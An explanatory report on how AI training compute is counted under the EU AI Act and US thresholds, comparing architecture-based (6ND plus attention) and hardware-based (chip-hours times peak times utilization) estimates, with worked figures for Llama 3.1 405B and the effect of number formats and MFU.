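# Counting training compute when numerical precision and hardware utilization vary

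## What a declared training-compute figure measures

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while the model processes a large body of data. For a language model, that data is mostly text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers usually report training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

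Governments use total training compute to decide which models to scrutinize. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as potentially posing systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The usual American threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which was used in a 2023 executive order, since revoked, and is used in SB 53, the law on frontier models that California adopted in 2025.

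These laws do not fix one method of counting. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, lets a developer either track the use of its chips or work from the model's design, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, targeted dataset) and the generation of private synthetic data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the long first run on general data, because fine-tuning usually adds around 1% and the known links between compute and performance come from pre-training. Counting only pre-training was a fair approximation when they wrote, but it is less accurate now, since DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent roughly a fifth of the compute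 for its R1 model after pre-training. Even two developers who agree on which compute to include can count the same run differently, because of the number format and the speed of the machines.

### Operations, speeds and formats

A floating-point operation (FLOP, both singular and plural) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, which represents a number as a string of digits and an exponent that places the point. For example, 12.345 becomes 12345 × 10^−3, though chips use base two. People often confuse FLOP, an amount of computation, with FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), a speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to how fast it is going. In Heim and Koessler's example, an NVIDIA A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week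 completes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, regardless of what it computes. Converting chip-hours to training compute requires the chip's average speed, just as converting driving time to distance requires the car's average speed.

A chip's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits it uses to store each value. Older training runs used FP32, with 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 but divide them differently between digits and exponent. FP8 uses 8 bits and FP4 uses 4. Narrower formats can represent fewer distinct values (65,536 with 16 bits, 256 with 8, and 16 with 4), but the chip moves fewer bits and needs less circuitry for each multiplication. Halving the width typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's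 Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper.

Developers adopt new training formats gradually. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traced the training format of 272 notable models and found that FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models by about their third year. In May 2025 BF16 was the default, late in its cycle, and FP8 was emerging. On the same pattern, FP8 would become standard around 2028, with 4-bit training possibly following. The sample overrepresents developers who publish details, so it provides little information about several of the best-known recent models. Early adopters tended to be near the frontier in compute, which suggests that new formats reach the models regulators care about most before the rest.

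Peak throughput is the most operations per second a chip can do in a given format, as listed on its datasheet. Realised throughput is what a training run achieves, and it is always lower because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by peak throughput. It excludes extra work, such as recalculating results discarded to save memory. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. In that range, the A100 in the example above would do between 0.4 and 1.1 × 10^20 useful operations in its week, compared with 1.9 × 10^20 at peak throughput.

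### Why compute stands in for capability

During pre-training a language model learns to predict the next token, and its loss is a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, a pattern they call a scaling law. A common form is

L ≈ L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, L₀ the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b positive constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. The formula assumes that the developer enlarges the model and the dataset together in sensible proportion. Because C appears as a power, equal ratios of compute bring equal proportional gains. Take b = 0.05, a value picked only for illustration. Ten times the compute then removes about 11% of the loss above L₀, and the next tenfold removes about 11% of what remains.

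The regularity is strong enough to use for forecasting. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. The pattern is noisier across developers but still clear. Erben and colleagues reproduce an Epoch AI chart of 231 language models in which larger runs reach lower loss.

Loss predicts capability less closely than compute predicts loss. Heim and Koessler accept that some abilities seem to appear in jumps while loss improves smoothly, and that larger models have done worse on a few tasks. Compute predicts average performance across many benchmarks better than performance on any single task. Post-training further weakens the link between compute and capability. Erben and colleagues describe Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from an existing model. One stage of its post-training,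 on pairs of better and worse answers, used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the original model's training compute, and raised the aggregate score from 58.2 to 61.2.

Better algorithms also lower the compute needed to reach a given loss. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement for language models halves about every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A figure of 10^25 FLOP therefore corresponds to more capability in 2026 than in 2023. It seems safest to use training compute to compare models of about the same date, and even then only as a rough filter.

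Training compute remains in the laws mostly because developers can estimate it before a model exists, while regulators can test a model's abilities only afterward. Developers base the estimate on the planned size of the model and dataset, and they know the figure fairly well by the time of release. A large run takes thousands of chips and millions of dollars, so they have to plan it in detail anyway. Erben and colleagues think a company would normally know, one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins, that a model will cross a threshold. The first figure a regulator receives may therefore be a forecast based on an assumed utilization.

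### Three counts

The architecture-based count, which Erben and colleagues call the parameter-based approach, uses the model's size and the number of training tokens to estimate how many multiplications and additions training mathematically requires. The estimate is about six operations per active parameter per token (active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token). It does not depend on the number format or the speed of the chips, so a run in FP4 and a run in BF16 with the same model and data get the same figure. An outsider who wants to repeat the calculation needs the model's design and the size of the dataset, which many developers keep secret.

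The hardware-based count multiplies the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak throughput and their utilization, or takes the number of operations from machine logs. Chips and hours are easier for an outsider to learn than a model's design, since a cloud provider knows both. The other two factors are the weak points, because peak throughput depends on the numerical format, which the estimator has to know, and utilization can differ threefold between runs.

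A precision-weighted count takes the operations from either approach and gives less weight to those in narrower formats. The simplest rule weights by bit width, so an FP8 operation counts as half a BF16 operation and an FP4 operation as a quarter. The European Commission instead tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The argument for weighting is that a lower-precision operation takes less silicon and energy and may contribute less to what the model learns. Whether it does contribute less has to be tested, and bit width may not be a good guide.

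### One chip for one hour

An example with invented, round numbers shows how the counts can differ. A hypothetical chip can do at most 4 × 10^18 operations an hour in BF16, and its peak doubles each time the format's width halves, to 8 × 10^18 in FP8 and 16 × 10^18 in FP4. Utilization falls as the format narrows, because some of the work, such as updating the parameters, stays in a wider format and does not speed up. "Bits processed" means operations multiplied by the width of the format.

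| One chip, one hour (invented numbers) | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operations at peak throughput (10^18) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Operations realised (10^18) | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Utilization (MFU) | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| Bits processed at peak throughput (10^18) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Bits processed in the run (10^18) | 32 | 28 | 24 |

In the example, switching from BF16 to FP4 triples the operations counted for one hour on the same chip and reduces the bits processed by a quarter, while chip-hours stay at one. If the chip reached its datasheet peak in both formats, operations would quadruple and bits processed would stay the same.

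Suppose an analyst knows only that one chip ran for one hour. If she assumes BF16 and 50% utilization, she estimates 2 × 10^18 operations, which is a third of the true number for the FP4 hour. If she learns that the format was FP4 but still assumes 50% utilization, she estimates 8 × 10^18, a third too many. Most of the error in the first estimate comes from assuming the wrong format, which produces an undercount that could make a large training run look small.

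If the job is fixed instead of the hour, a run that needs 6 × 10^18 operations takes three chip-hours in BF16, about 1.7 in FP8 and one in FP4. The architecture-based count is 6 × 10^18 in all three formats. Weighting each operation by its bit width relative to BF16 gives 6 × 10^18, 3 × 10^18 and 1.5 × 10^18 respectively.

A threefold discrepancy in a compute figure matters little for predicting loss. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, tripling compute removes about 5% of the loss above L₀. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a factor of three is also only eight to ten months of growth. The discrepancy matters a good deal for a legal threshold, because a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below the EU's threshold if its compute were undercounted by a factor of three.

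Which count best tracks capability depends on how much an FP8 or FP4 operation lowers the loss compared with one in BF16. If it lowers the loss nearly as much, chip-hours and precision-weighted counts will increasingly understate the training compute of new models as formats narrow. If it lowers the loss much less, a count that weights all operations equally will overstate it.

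## Counting operations from the model's architecture

The architecture-based count uses a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters (all of them, in an ordinary dense model) and D the number of tokens the model processes during training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used it to relate compute to loss, and it remains the usual convention. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still treats it as the standard approximation for dense models.

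### Where the six comes from

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are rectangular grids of parameters. The computer represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. The chip multiplies each parameter by one input number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. A matrix that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million parameters, so it requires 2 million FLOP per token.

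*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) itemizes these operations for a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The width, h, is the length of each token's list. In each layer, multiplying by the matrices around the attention step (explained below) takes 8h² FLOP per token. The feed-forward block, which stretches the list to four times its length and shrinks it again, takes 16h². The layer has 12h² parameters and uses 24h² FLOP per token, so the ratio is again two FLOP per parameter. The forward pass, which runs a token through the whole model, therefore takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters.

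The program then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backward through the layers to find how each parameter should change. For each matrix, it calculates how the parameters affect the error, which it uses to update them, and how the matrix's inputs affect the error, which it passes to the previous layer. Each calculation takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations. The total for both passes is 6N per token.

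For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's Llama team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is also the figure Meta published. The calculation slightly overcounts because it includes the input embedding, a table of the numbers that represent each token. The program only looks these up, which involves no multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues leave embeddings out of N. In Llama 3.1 405B the table holds 128,000 × 16,384 entries, about 2.1 billion parameters or 0.5% of the model, so the excess hardly matters at that size.

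### Passes that cost less than six

Some of the work in developing a model uses only the forward pass, which takes 2N operations per token. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, is a common example. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 2N for generating each token, 2N for running it through a fixed reference model and 6N for the training step, a total of 10N. Without a reference model, the total is 8N.

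Discarded output can raise the compute count, because the European Commission's rule on private synthetic data also covers samples that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples, keeps 10 and trains the same model on them, generation takes 20N operations per token kept and training takes 6N, assuming samples of equal length.

Frozen parameters, which the developer holds fixed while training other parts of the model, require four operations instead of six, as Erben and colleagues note. The program skips the calculation that would update them but still passes the error through them to reach the parts that are learning. When Meta added image recognition to Llama 3, it trained an image encoder and the layers connecting it to the language model, but kept the language model's parameters frozen.

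If no parameters before the frozen part are being trained, the backward pass can stop there, and the count falls to two operations. The text-to-video training run in *Innata-0* (2026) included a frozen component that compresses the video before the main model processes it. Its forward pass alone added about 23% to the main model's operations, so counting only the trained parameters would have missed nearly a fifth of the total.

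### The attention term

In the attention step, a model compares each token with the others in its context, the text it processes at once, and draws information from the relevant ones. The comparisons multiply numbers derived from the text by one another, not by parameters, so 6N does not include these operations.

In a context of s tokens, each layer spends 2sh operations per token on computing the comparison scores and another 2sh on combining information according to the scores. The backward pass costs twice as much as these two steps together, or 8sh, which brings the total to 12sh. With L layers, the cost per training token becomes

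6N + 12 × L × h × s

Google's paper on its PaLM model popularized this version, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) restates.

A second convention counts only half of the comparisons between tokens. A language model that predicts the next token may look only at earlier ones, which on average make up half the context, so software can skip the rest. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use 6 × L × h × s, as does *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on AI-written training software. The halved version seems closer to what the mathematics requires, but the full one is also common, and a developer who uses it should say so.

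Since N is about 12 × L × h² in a standard transformer, the attention term divided by 6N comes to s/6h in the full version and s/12h in the halved one. Only the ratio of context length to width matters. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, which gives:

| Per training token, Llama 3.1 405B | 8,000-token context | 131,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| 6N (10^12 FLOP) | 2.43 | 2.43 |
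| Attention, full (10^12 FLOP) | 0.20 | 3.25 |
| Attention, halved (10^12 FLOP) | 0.10 | 1.62 |
| Attention, full, as share of 6N | 8% | 134% |
| Attention, halved, as share of 6N | 4% | 67% |

At 8,000 tokens, the term is a small correction under either convention. At 131,000 tokens, the full version is larger than 6N, so the short formula counts less than half of the operations.

Erben and colleagues give 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP as the detailed figure for the whole run, with about 5% of the training on 131,000-token texts and the rest on 8,000-token texts. The halved term reproduces their number:

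- short contexts: 0.95 × 15.6 × 10^12 tokens × 0.099 × 10^12 FLOP ≈ 0.15 × 10^25
- long contexts: 0.05 × 15.6 × 10^12 tokens × 1.62 × 10^12 FLOP ≈ 0.13 × 10^25
- total with 6ND: 3.79 + 0.15 + 0.13 ≈ 4.06 × 10^25 (before rounding)

The full term would give 4.34 × 10^25. The long contexts account for 5% of the tokens but nearly half of the attention compute.

Even 4.06 × 10^25 is probably a little high. Meta lengthened the context in stages over about 800 billion tokens, so only some of those tokens were processed at the longest context length. It also blocked attention between unrelated documents that shared a context, which removes more comparisons. The saving can be large when documents are short. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates that attention accounts for about 2% of pre-training operations under such a rule, and leaves it out of the count.

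The short formula greatly undercounts operations for contexts far beyond 131,000 tokens. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) counts the operations in one forward pass of Llama 3 405B over a million tokens. The parameters account for 8.1 × 10^17 FLOP, and attention, in the halved version, accounts for about five times as much, 4.1 × 10^18 FLOP.

Small models reach this point sooner because they are narrower. In *ForgeTrain*, attention takes 18.8% of the operations of a model with 0.5 billion parameters at a context of only 4,096 tokens. *Don't be lazy* (2025) counts every type of operation for a deep, narrow model with 1.6 billion parameters and gets 3.96 × 10^20 FLOP, 27% more than the 3.1 × 10^20 that 6ND gives. This matters for the EU's lower threshold because the Commission set it by looking at models with around one billion parameters. The Commission treats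 10^23 FLOP as the sign that a model able to generate language, or images or video from text, is general-purpose.

### The condition in the Commission's guidelines

The Commission recommends 6ND for "some dense large language models." In footnote 13, it explains that "large" means having far more parameters than a twelfth of the context length in tokens, which makes the context-dependent part of the compute negligible.

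Llama 3.1 405B easily meets the footnote's condition. One twelfth of its 131,000-token context length is about 10,900, and the model has 405 billion parameters, 37 million times as many. Yet attention at that context length adds between 67% and 134% to 6N. The condition as written would exclude the model only if its context approached 5 trillion tokens. Any language model of practical interest meets the condition at any context length in use, so the footnote doesn't separate the cases where 6ND works from those where it fails.

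This is probably a slip. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, use the same fraction but compare one twelfth of the context with the model's *width*. Their condition follows from the arithmetic above, since the halved attention term is s/12h of 6N. Llama's width of 16,384 is about 25 times one twelfth of an 8,000-token context, so the short formula is fine there. It is only 1.5 times one twelfth of a 131,000-token context, which is too close for the short formula to be reliable.

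The Commission separately requires estimates to be accurate to within 30%, which limits the error from using 6ND. For a model shaped like Llama 3.1 405B, 6ND stays within that margin up to an average context of about 59,000 tokens with the halved attention term, or 29,000 with the full one. The average context in Meta's run was well below both. A developer who trained entirely on 131,000-token contexts could satisfy the footnote and still miss the accuracy requirement by a wide margin.

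### Recomputation and small operations

The backward pass needs many of the intermediate results, called activations, that the forward pass produced. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard most of them and calculate them again when needed. Recomputing everything adds another forward pass, which raises the count from 6N to 8N operations per token.

The Commission lets developers leave this work out, as does the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies. The Forum argues that the extra operations only save memory and do not make the model more capable. This seems right to me arithmetically, because two developers who train the same model on the same data end up with essentially the same model, even if one stores activations and the other recomputes them.

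Korthikanti and colleagues (2022) found in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* that recomputing everything in one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model lengthened the combined forward and backward pass by 39%, compared with the 33% predicted from the operation count. Their alternative recomputes only the attention step, whose results take up a lot of memory but need little computation. It adds 2.7% to the operations for GPT-3 and 1.6% for a 530-billion-parameter model. The correction for recomputation can therefore range from zero to a third, depending on the software. Llama 3.1 405B needed no correction in the main training stage, because Meta had enough memory to train on 8,000-token contexts without recomputing.

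Some published formulas count the operations used to recompute activations, which the Commission's rules exclude. Narayanan and colleagues' formula starts from 24h² per layer and multiplies by four instead of three because their software recomputed activations. Erben and colleagues point readers to the appendix with this formula for runs with very long contexts. Using the formula unchanged gives a total about a third too high.

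The count also omits normalization (rescaling the numbers between layers), the addition of bias terms and the parameter update. These involve few operations compared with the matrix multiplications, and *ForgeTrain* calls their FLOP negligible. But it finds that they still take measurable time because the chip has to move data, so they lower a run's utilization.

The Forum accepts any set of approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Its examples include embeddings, biases, normalization and the small networks that route tokens in sparse models, but not attention. Attention adds about 7% in the Llama run, so the error from using 6ND alone would exceed the Forum's tolerance but stay well within the Commission's.

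### Software counters

Developers can use software to count operations. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training AI models, includes a tool called FlopCounterMode. It intercepts the operations a program launches and calculates the FLOP in each matrix multiplication from the shapes of the matrices. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mkn FLOP, regardless of the values in them.

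A counter of this kind does not use the number format in its calculation, so it returns the same total for a training step in FP32, BF16 or FP8. This fits the Commission's rule that all operations count equally. The counter automates the architecture-based count and does not take measurements from the chip.

The result depends on which part of training the developer runs under the counter. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of fitting scaling laws, uses PyTorch's counter for models that handle images and text. It measures one forward pass and multiplies by the number of training samples. As described, this omits the backward pass and gives about a third of the full training compute, while the same paper's formula for language models includes the factor of six. A counter that runs through the backward pass can overcount because it includes recomputed activations. A count based on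 tensor shapes normally gives the full attention term, even if the software skips some comparisons, because skipping them doesn't change the shapes.

Figures that look like measurements may come from a formula. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tools for analysing AI infrastructure, reads the operation count for Google's TPU chips from execution records, where the compiler has written it. For GPUs, it calculates operations per token from the model's design, so the "observed" FLOP/s is the number of tokens per second multiplied by a version of 6N. A utilization figure obtained this way cannot confirm a declared operation count, because both use the same formula.

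### Errors that change the result

Dividing a declared figure by N × D gives the number of operations per parameter per token, which should be 6 plus a little for attention. Most counting errors move it by a recognizable amount. For Llama 3.1 405B:

| How the developer counts | Result (10^25 FLOP) | Result ÷ (N × D) |
|---|---|---|
| Short formula | 3.8 | 6 |
| With halved attention term | 4.1 | 6.4 |
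| Multiply-add as one operation | 1.9 | 3 |
| Forward pass only | 1.3 | 2 |
| Full recomputation included | 5.1 | 8 |
| Backward pass added twice | 16 | 26 |
| Planned tokens instead of actual | 4.0 | 6.4 |

Counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation is the most common source of factor-of-two disagreements between papers, according to the blog guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*. Chips perform the pair in a single step, but manufacturers count it as two operations when they state peak throughput, so counting it as one also halves the calculated utilization. Meta's reported 38% to 43% would become about 20%, which is low but not impossible, so the quotient is the better test. A model that took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be counted at 0.8 × 10^25, below the EU threshold.

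The factor of 26 comes from a real formula. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) adapts an NVIDIA calculation that gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B at 8,000-token contexts, in line with the other estimates. The paper then multiplies by four to account for the backward pass, which the formula's coefficients already appear to include. The same multiplication would put Llama 3.1 405B above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

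If a developer ignores the extra operations that long contexts require, the declared count divided by the product of parameters and training tokens is exactly 6, which looks correct. Signs of the omission are a hardware-based count well above the declared figure, or utilization that seems to drop sharply during the long-context stage. Erben and colleagues recommend the detailed formula when the two counts diverge, which requires the developer to disclose the length of the training texts.

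Errors in D are harder to spot. Meta's scaling experiments suggested training a 402-billion-parameter model on 16.55 trillion tokens, but the team trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion. Using the planned token count would have raised the result by 6%, to almost the same figure as a correct count that includes attention. Confusing the size of the dataset with the number of tokens processed can cause a much larger error. One of the Commission's example models was trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. Its training compute is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but a developer who entered the dataset's size as D would report about 10^21. Dividing that figure by the parameter count and D would still give 6, so only the training logs would reveal the mistake.

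## Estimating operations from chip-hours and machine logs

An outsider who knows neither a model's size nor its number of training tokens can still estimate its compute from the machines that trained it. The European Commission gives this formula in its guidelines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters, as in 6ND), L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak throughput of one chip and U the average utilization. N × L is the run's chip-hours converted to chip-seconds. For a dense model trained in BF16, H is the BF16 speed on the datasheet, which for NVIDIA's H100 is 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s). H is harder to choose for narrower formats and for chips whose makers quote speeds for sparse matrices.

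One of the Commission's examples is a language model with about one billion parameters. Its model card, the fact sheet that a developer publishes with a model, gives 370,000 hours on H100s:

370,000 h × 3,600 s/h × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission reports 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It took the hours from the developer but assumed the 50% utilization. That assumption matters more in its other hardware example, an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100s. At 300 TFLOP/s and 50% utilization, training took 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. At 46% utilization, the model would fall below the threshold.

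For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission averages their peaks, weighted by the number of chips of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The weighted average is correct only if all types ran for the same time at the same utilization, so calculating each type separately is safer.

### The peak on the datasheet

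*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) shows where NVIDIA's 989 TFLOP/s comes from. An H100 has 132 compute units, each of which can do 4,096 BF16 operations per clock cycle at up to 1,830 MHz, which gives 989.4 TFLOP/s. Most of the chip can run at 1,980 MHz, but the tensor cores, which multiply matrices, cannot reach that speed in BF16. Using the faster clock would therefore overstate the peak by 8%.

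A chip may not reach its datasheet peak even when it only multiplies matrices. Pedersen and colleagues found that an H100's clock averaged 1,352 MHz, 74% of the maximum, during a long series of large BF16 multiplications. The chip slows down to limit its power draw and temperature. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training with cheaper chips, reports a similar shortfall for NVIDIA's L40S, which reached about 270 of its advertised 362 TFLOP/s in a single large multiplication. Two consumer chips exceeded their ratings by 3% and 8%.

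These gaps between rated and achievable speed cause errors when an estimator uses a utilization figure from a different chip. For example, software that reaches 40% of peak on a chip that can attain its rating might reach only 30% on an L40S. The gaps cause no error if the developer measured utilization on the same chip against the same datasheet number, because the measured utilization already reflects the lower achievable speed.

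### MFU and two figures that resemble it

MFU is the right value for U in the Commission's formula because both MFU and the Commission's rules exclude recomputed work. Developers measure MFU by timing training steps. In an example from NVIDIA's benchmarking guide for Llama 3.1 405B, a cluster processes 252 sequences of 8,192 tokens in 12.8 seconds. Each sequence takes 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP, so the cluster does 4.3 × 10^17 useful operations per second, which equals the BF16 peak of 432 H100s. If the cluster had 1,024 H100s, its MFU would be 42%.

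A developer who puts its own MFU into the formula gets the architecture-based count back:

MFU = (FLOP per token × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × peak)

If a developer calculates utilization (U) from FLOP per token and token throughput, multiplying U by the number of chips, the peak FLOP/s per chip and the training time in seconds just gives FLOP per token times the number of tokens. The peak cancels, so a wrong peak doesn't change the result if the developer uses the same value to calculate U and to multiply by it. The hardware-based count is independent of the architecture-based one only if U comes from another source, such as similar runs or the chips' own counters.

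Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chip executes, including recomputed activations. It is therefore at least as high as MFU, as *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* explains, and a third higher when the software recomputes all activations. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found such a case. The software for a model that generates images and video reported an MFU of 26%, while the chips' counters indicated 34%. The software's formula had left out recomputation, and including it raised the figure to 33%. Using 34% for U would overstate the required count by about a third.

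Monitoring tools show "GPU utilization", which Splunk's *GPU Metrics* defines as the percentage of time the chip spends executing compute programs. A chip can therefore score close to 100% even if it spends most of an hour waiting for data from memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that when memory speed limits the work, GPU utilization may stay high while MFU drops.

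The Commission's formula calls U "GPU utilisation" without defining it, so it is easy to mistake U for the utilisation figure a monitoring tool reports. Erben and colleagues define it as achieved throughput as a share of peak. If a monitoring tool had shown 95% for the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B, entering that figure for U would have given an estimate of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold and more than two and a half times the true count.

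### Why MFU stays far below 100%

The small operations that the architecture-based count omits, such as normalization, take up a large share of the time. Large models also must be split across many chips, which sit idle while they exchange results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates this overhead at 10% to 15% with 64 chips under one common method. If the scheduler spreads a job randomly across a 512-chip cluster, network congestion can make the job two to three times slower.

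Another way to split a model is to give each group of chips a few layers and pass the data along like an assembly line. The later groups are idle until the first data arrives, and the earlier ones are idle after the last data has left. With p groups and each batch divided into m pieces, the idle share is about

(p − 1) ÷ (p + m − 1)

Four groups waste 25% of their time with 9 pieces and 15% with 17, which matches the *Guide*'s range of 15% to 25% for four groups.

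Other losses come from updating the parameters, loading data, saving copies of the model and restarting after a failure. Failures seem to have little effect. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a chip failure every three hours lowered MFU in the Llama 3 run by only about 1%. Meta's paper, as quoted by the blogger Willison, reports that throughput also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat. Simple mistakes can lower utilization far more. On one robotics job with 256 H100s, Pedersen and colleagues found that someone had left a debugging option on, so the chips kept stopping to check each other's messages. Switching it off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5.

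The range of 20% to 60% for language models that Erben and colleagues use goes back to 2022, when Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models if nothing better is known. Newer published values tend to lie in the lower half of the range or below it:

- The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% of the BF16 peak for steady pre-training, and 18% once the slow steps after each restart are included.
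- Pedersen and colleagues found an average of 25% across 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran in August and September 2025, on between 8 and 5,888 H100s. The average for a collection of NVIDIA's internal clusters over two weeks was about 20%, against the 35% to 50% they consider healthy.
- *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports 1.43% for a recommendation model, the kind that ranks videos for a user. Such models spend most of their effort looking things up in large tables and do little matrix multiplication.

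The NVIDIA averages include many small, untuned experiments, so they may be a poor guide to a large run whose developer has a strong incentive to use its chips efficiently. However, utilization in that sample showed no clear trend with size: jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35% and jobs on 5,888 chips averaged 14%. The Beam figure is stronger evidence because it comes from a model's main pre-training run. For a modern language model, 30% looks like a better default than the Commission's 50%, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Neither default would be useful for a recommendation model.

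Utilization above 100% also occurs. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures FP4 runs against the BF16 peak, which an FP4 run can exceed.

### Llama 3.1 405B from its chip-hours

Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100 hours for training Llama 3.1 405B. At peak throughput the chips would have done

(30.84 × 10^6 h) × 3,600 s/h × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP

The peak total is above the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but the actual run stayed well below it. Dividing the architecture-based count of 3.8 × 10^25 by the peak total gives an implied utilization of 35%, and the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 gives 37%.

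Meta reports an MFU of 38% to 43%, so the chips appear to have done less useful work per hour than Meta measured. The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different periods. Developers usually measure MFU while training is running smoothly, but the card gives the total chip time for training, which probably includes restarts and other interruptions. Beam's MFU fell from 21% to 18% when its developers included the slow steps after restarts. The same proportional drop from 40%, the middle of Meta's range, would give 34%.

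The gap shows that multiplying total chip-hours by the MFU of a smoothly running stage overcounts operations, not that Meta's declared compute is wrong. With Meta's MFU range, that calculation gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% to 24% above the short formula's result.

Dividing chip-hours by the number of chips also gives a rough check on the length of the run. Erben and colleagues give 16,384 chips for this model, so 30.84 million chip-hours come to 78 days, within the two to four months they describe as usual for such systems.

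### What a wrong utilization does to the 30% margin

The Commission sets its 30% margin relative to the reported figure, so the true count has to lie, in the developer's best judgement, between 0.7 and 1.3 times what it reports. The developer must also document its assumptions. If the chips, hours and peak are exact, the same limits apply to utilization. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as the true count:

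| Assumed utilization | Estimate (10^25 FLOP) | True count relative to estimate | Actual utilizations within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | 73% higher | 14–26% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 15% higher | 21–39% |
| 40% | 4.4 | 14% lower | 28–52% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 31% lower | 35–65% |
| 60% | 6.6 | 42% lower | 42–78% |

With the Commission's assumed utilization of 50%, the estimate falls just outside the margin here. It would be within the margin if compared with the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 operations, which is 26% below the estimate. For a run like Beam's, with an MFU of 18%, assuming 50% would give 2.8 times the true count.

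No single assumed utilization keeps the estimate within the 30% margin across the usual range for language models. A developer would have to assume at most 29% for a run at 20% utilization and at least 46% for a run at 60%. Someone who knows only the chip-hours and the number format therefore cannot guarantee 30% accuracy, although the estimate will usually be right within a factor of two.

The developer can forecast utilization much more accurately because it tests the software on its own cluster before a large run, and utilization in those tests should be close to what the full run achieves. If it forecast 21% and got 18%, the result would be 14% below the forecast, which leaves room for errors elsewhere in the estimate.

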